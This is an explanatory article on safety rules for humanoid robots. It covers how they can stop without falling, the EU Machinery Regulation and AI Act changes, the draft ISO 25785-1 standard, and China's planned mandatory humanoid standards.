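An ordinary factory arm can stop and then switch off its motors. If a humanoid did the same and its joints went limp, its trunk could drop from 0.9 metres in about 0.43 seconds. Brakes could lock the joints instead, and a robot standing with its weight over both feet might then stay upright, but one in the middle of a stride would topple.

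The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a normal stop to bring the machine safely to rest and then cut power to its motors. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. The rules also allow an operational stop that leaves the motors powered, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A humanoid could therefore kneel or sit down before its motors lose power.

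But a humanoid has to balance while it kneels. The button, its wiring and the stop command can all be simple and engineered, but the robot still needs its balance layer for another second or two. If that layer is a neural network, a safe stop depends partly on learned software. This makes it much harder to separate safety from the rest of the control on a humanoid than on a fixed arm.

The regulation also requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and not to drop what they are holding. If the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. Faults in the hardware or the control logic must not create hazardous situations, however engineers produced the logic.

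### Safety rules as of December 2026

The regulation will apply to manufacturers from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. A correction listed by IBF Solutions moved the date from 14 January, which still appears in older summaries.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) sets extra rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. Such a machine must keep to its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where software performs a safety function, it must also be possible to record data on its safety decisions, and manufacturers must keep the data for a year. A machine-learning system of this kind must undergo outside assessment if it ensures a safety function.

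It is unclear how this wording applies to most robot policies, which are trained before release and then stay fixed until the next update. In a commentary, Cristal Standards (2025) argues that the rules cover behaviour learned during training as well as learning that continues in use. This interpretation has no legal force, but if it is right, companies have a strong reason to assign safety functions to engineered software and keep the learned policy within limits set by that software.

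A second law, in force since 27 July 2026, changes how the EU's AI Act applies to machines. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The law's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that keeps a 90-kilogram robot from falling on someone could well meet that condition.

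It would count as high-risk only if the machine also belongs to a category that requires outside assessment. The British government's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) says that AI alone does not put a machine in such a category, and that few machines are likely to qualify at present. For humanoids, the classification may depend largely on whether assessors treat balance as a safety function or as part of ordinary movement.

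More detailed technical requirements usually come from standards. ISO, the international standards body, explained in its proposal for a new standard that the existing rules for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around, while those for driverless trucks exclude machines that have to balance actively. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for robots with legs, wheels or other means of travel.

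Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication is due around mid-2028. Novanta, which is taking part in the drafting, says the group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. That would allow either an engineered or a learned balance layer, provided the maker can show it is safe. In 2026 ISO sent out a committee draft for consultation. The German standards body DIN has also opened a project to adopt the text as a European standard.

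The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would apply to Atlas in a factory but not to a humanoid that loads a family's dishwasher, for which ISO points to other standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that most research dealt with physical safety and that attention to standards lagged behind the technology.

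China is at an earlier stage but plans binding rules. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoids. One, on ethical design, would require robots to keep reminding people that they are machines and to get a user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. Others would cover electrical and mechanical safety. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and concerns plans to write the standards, so manufacturers do not yet have technical limits to design for.
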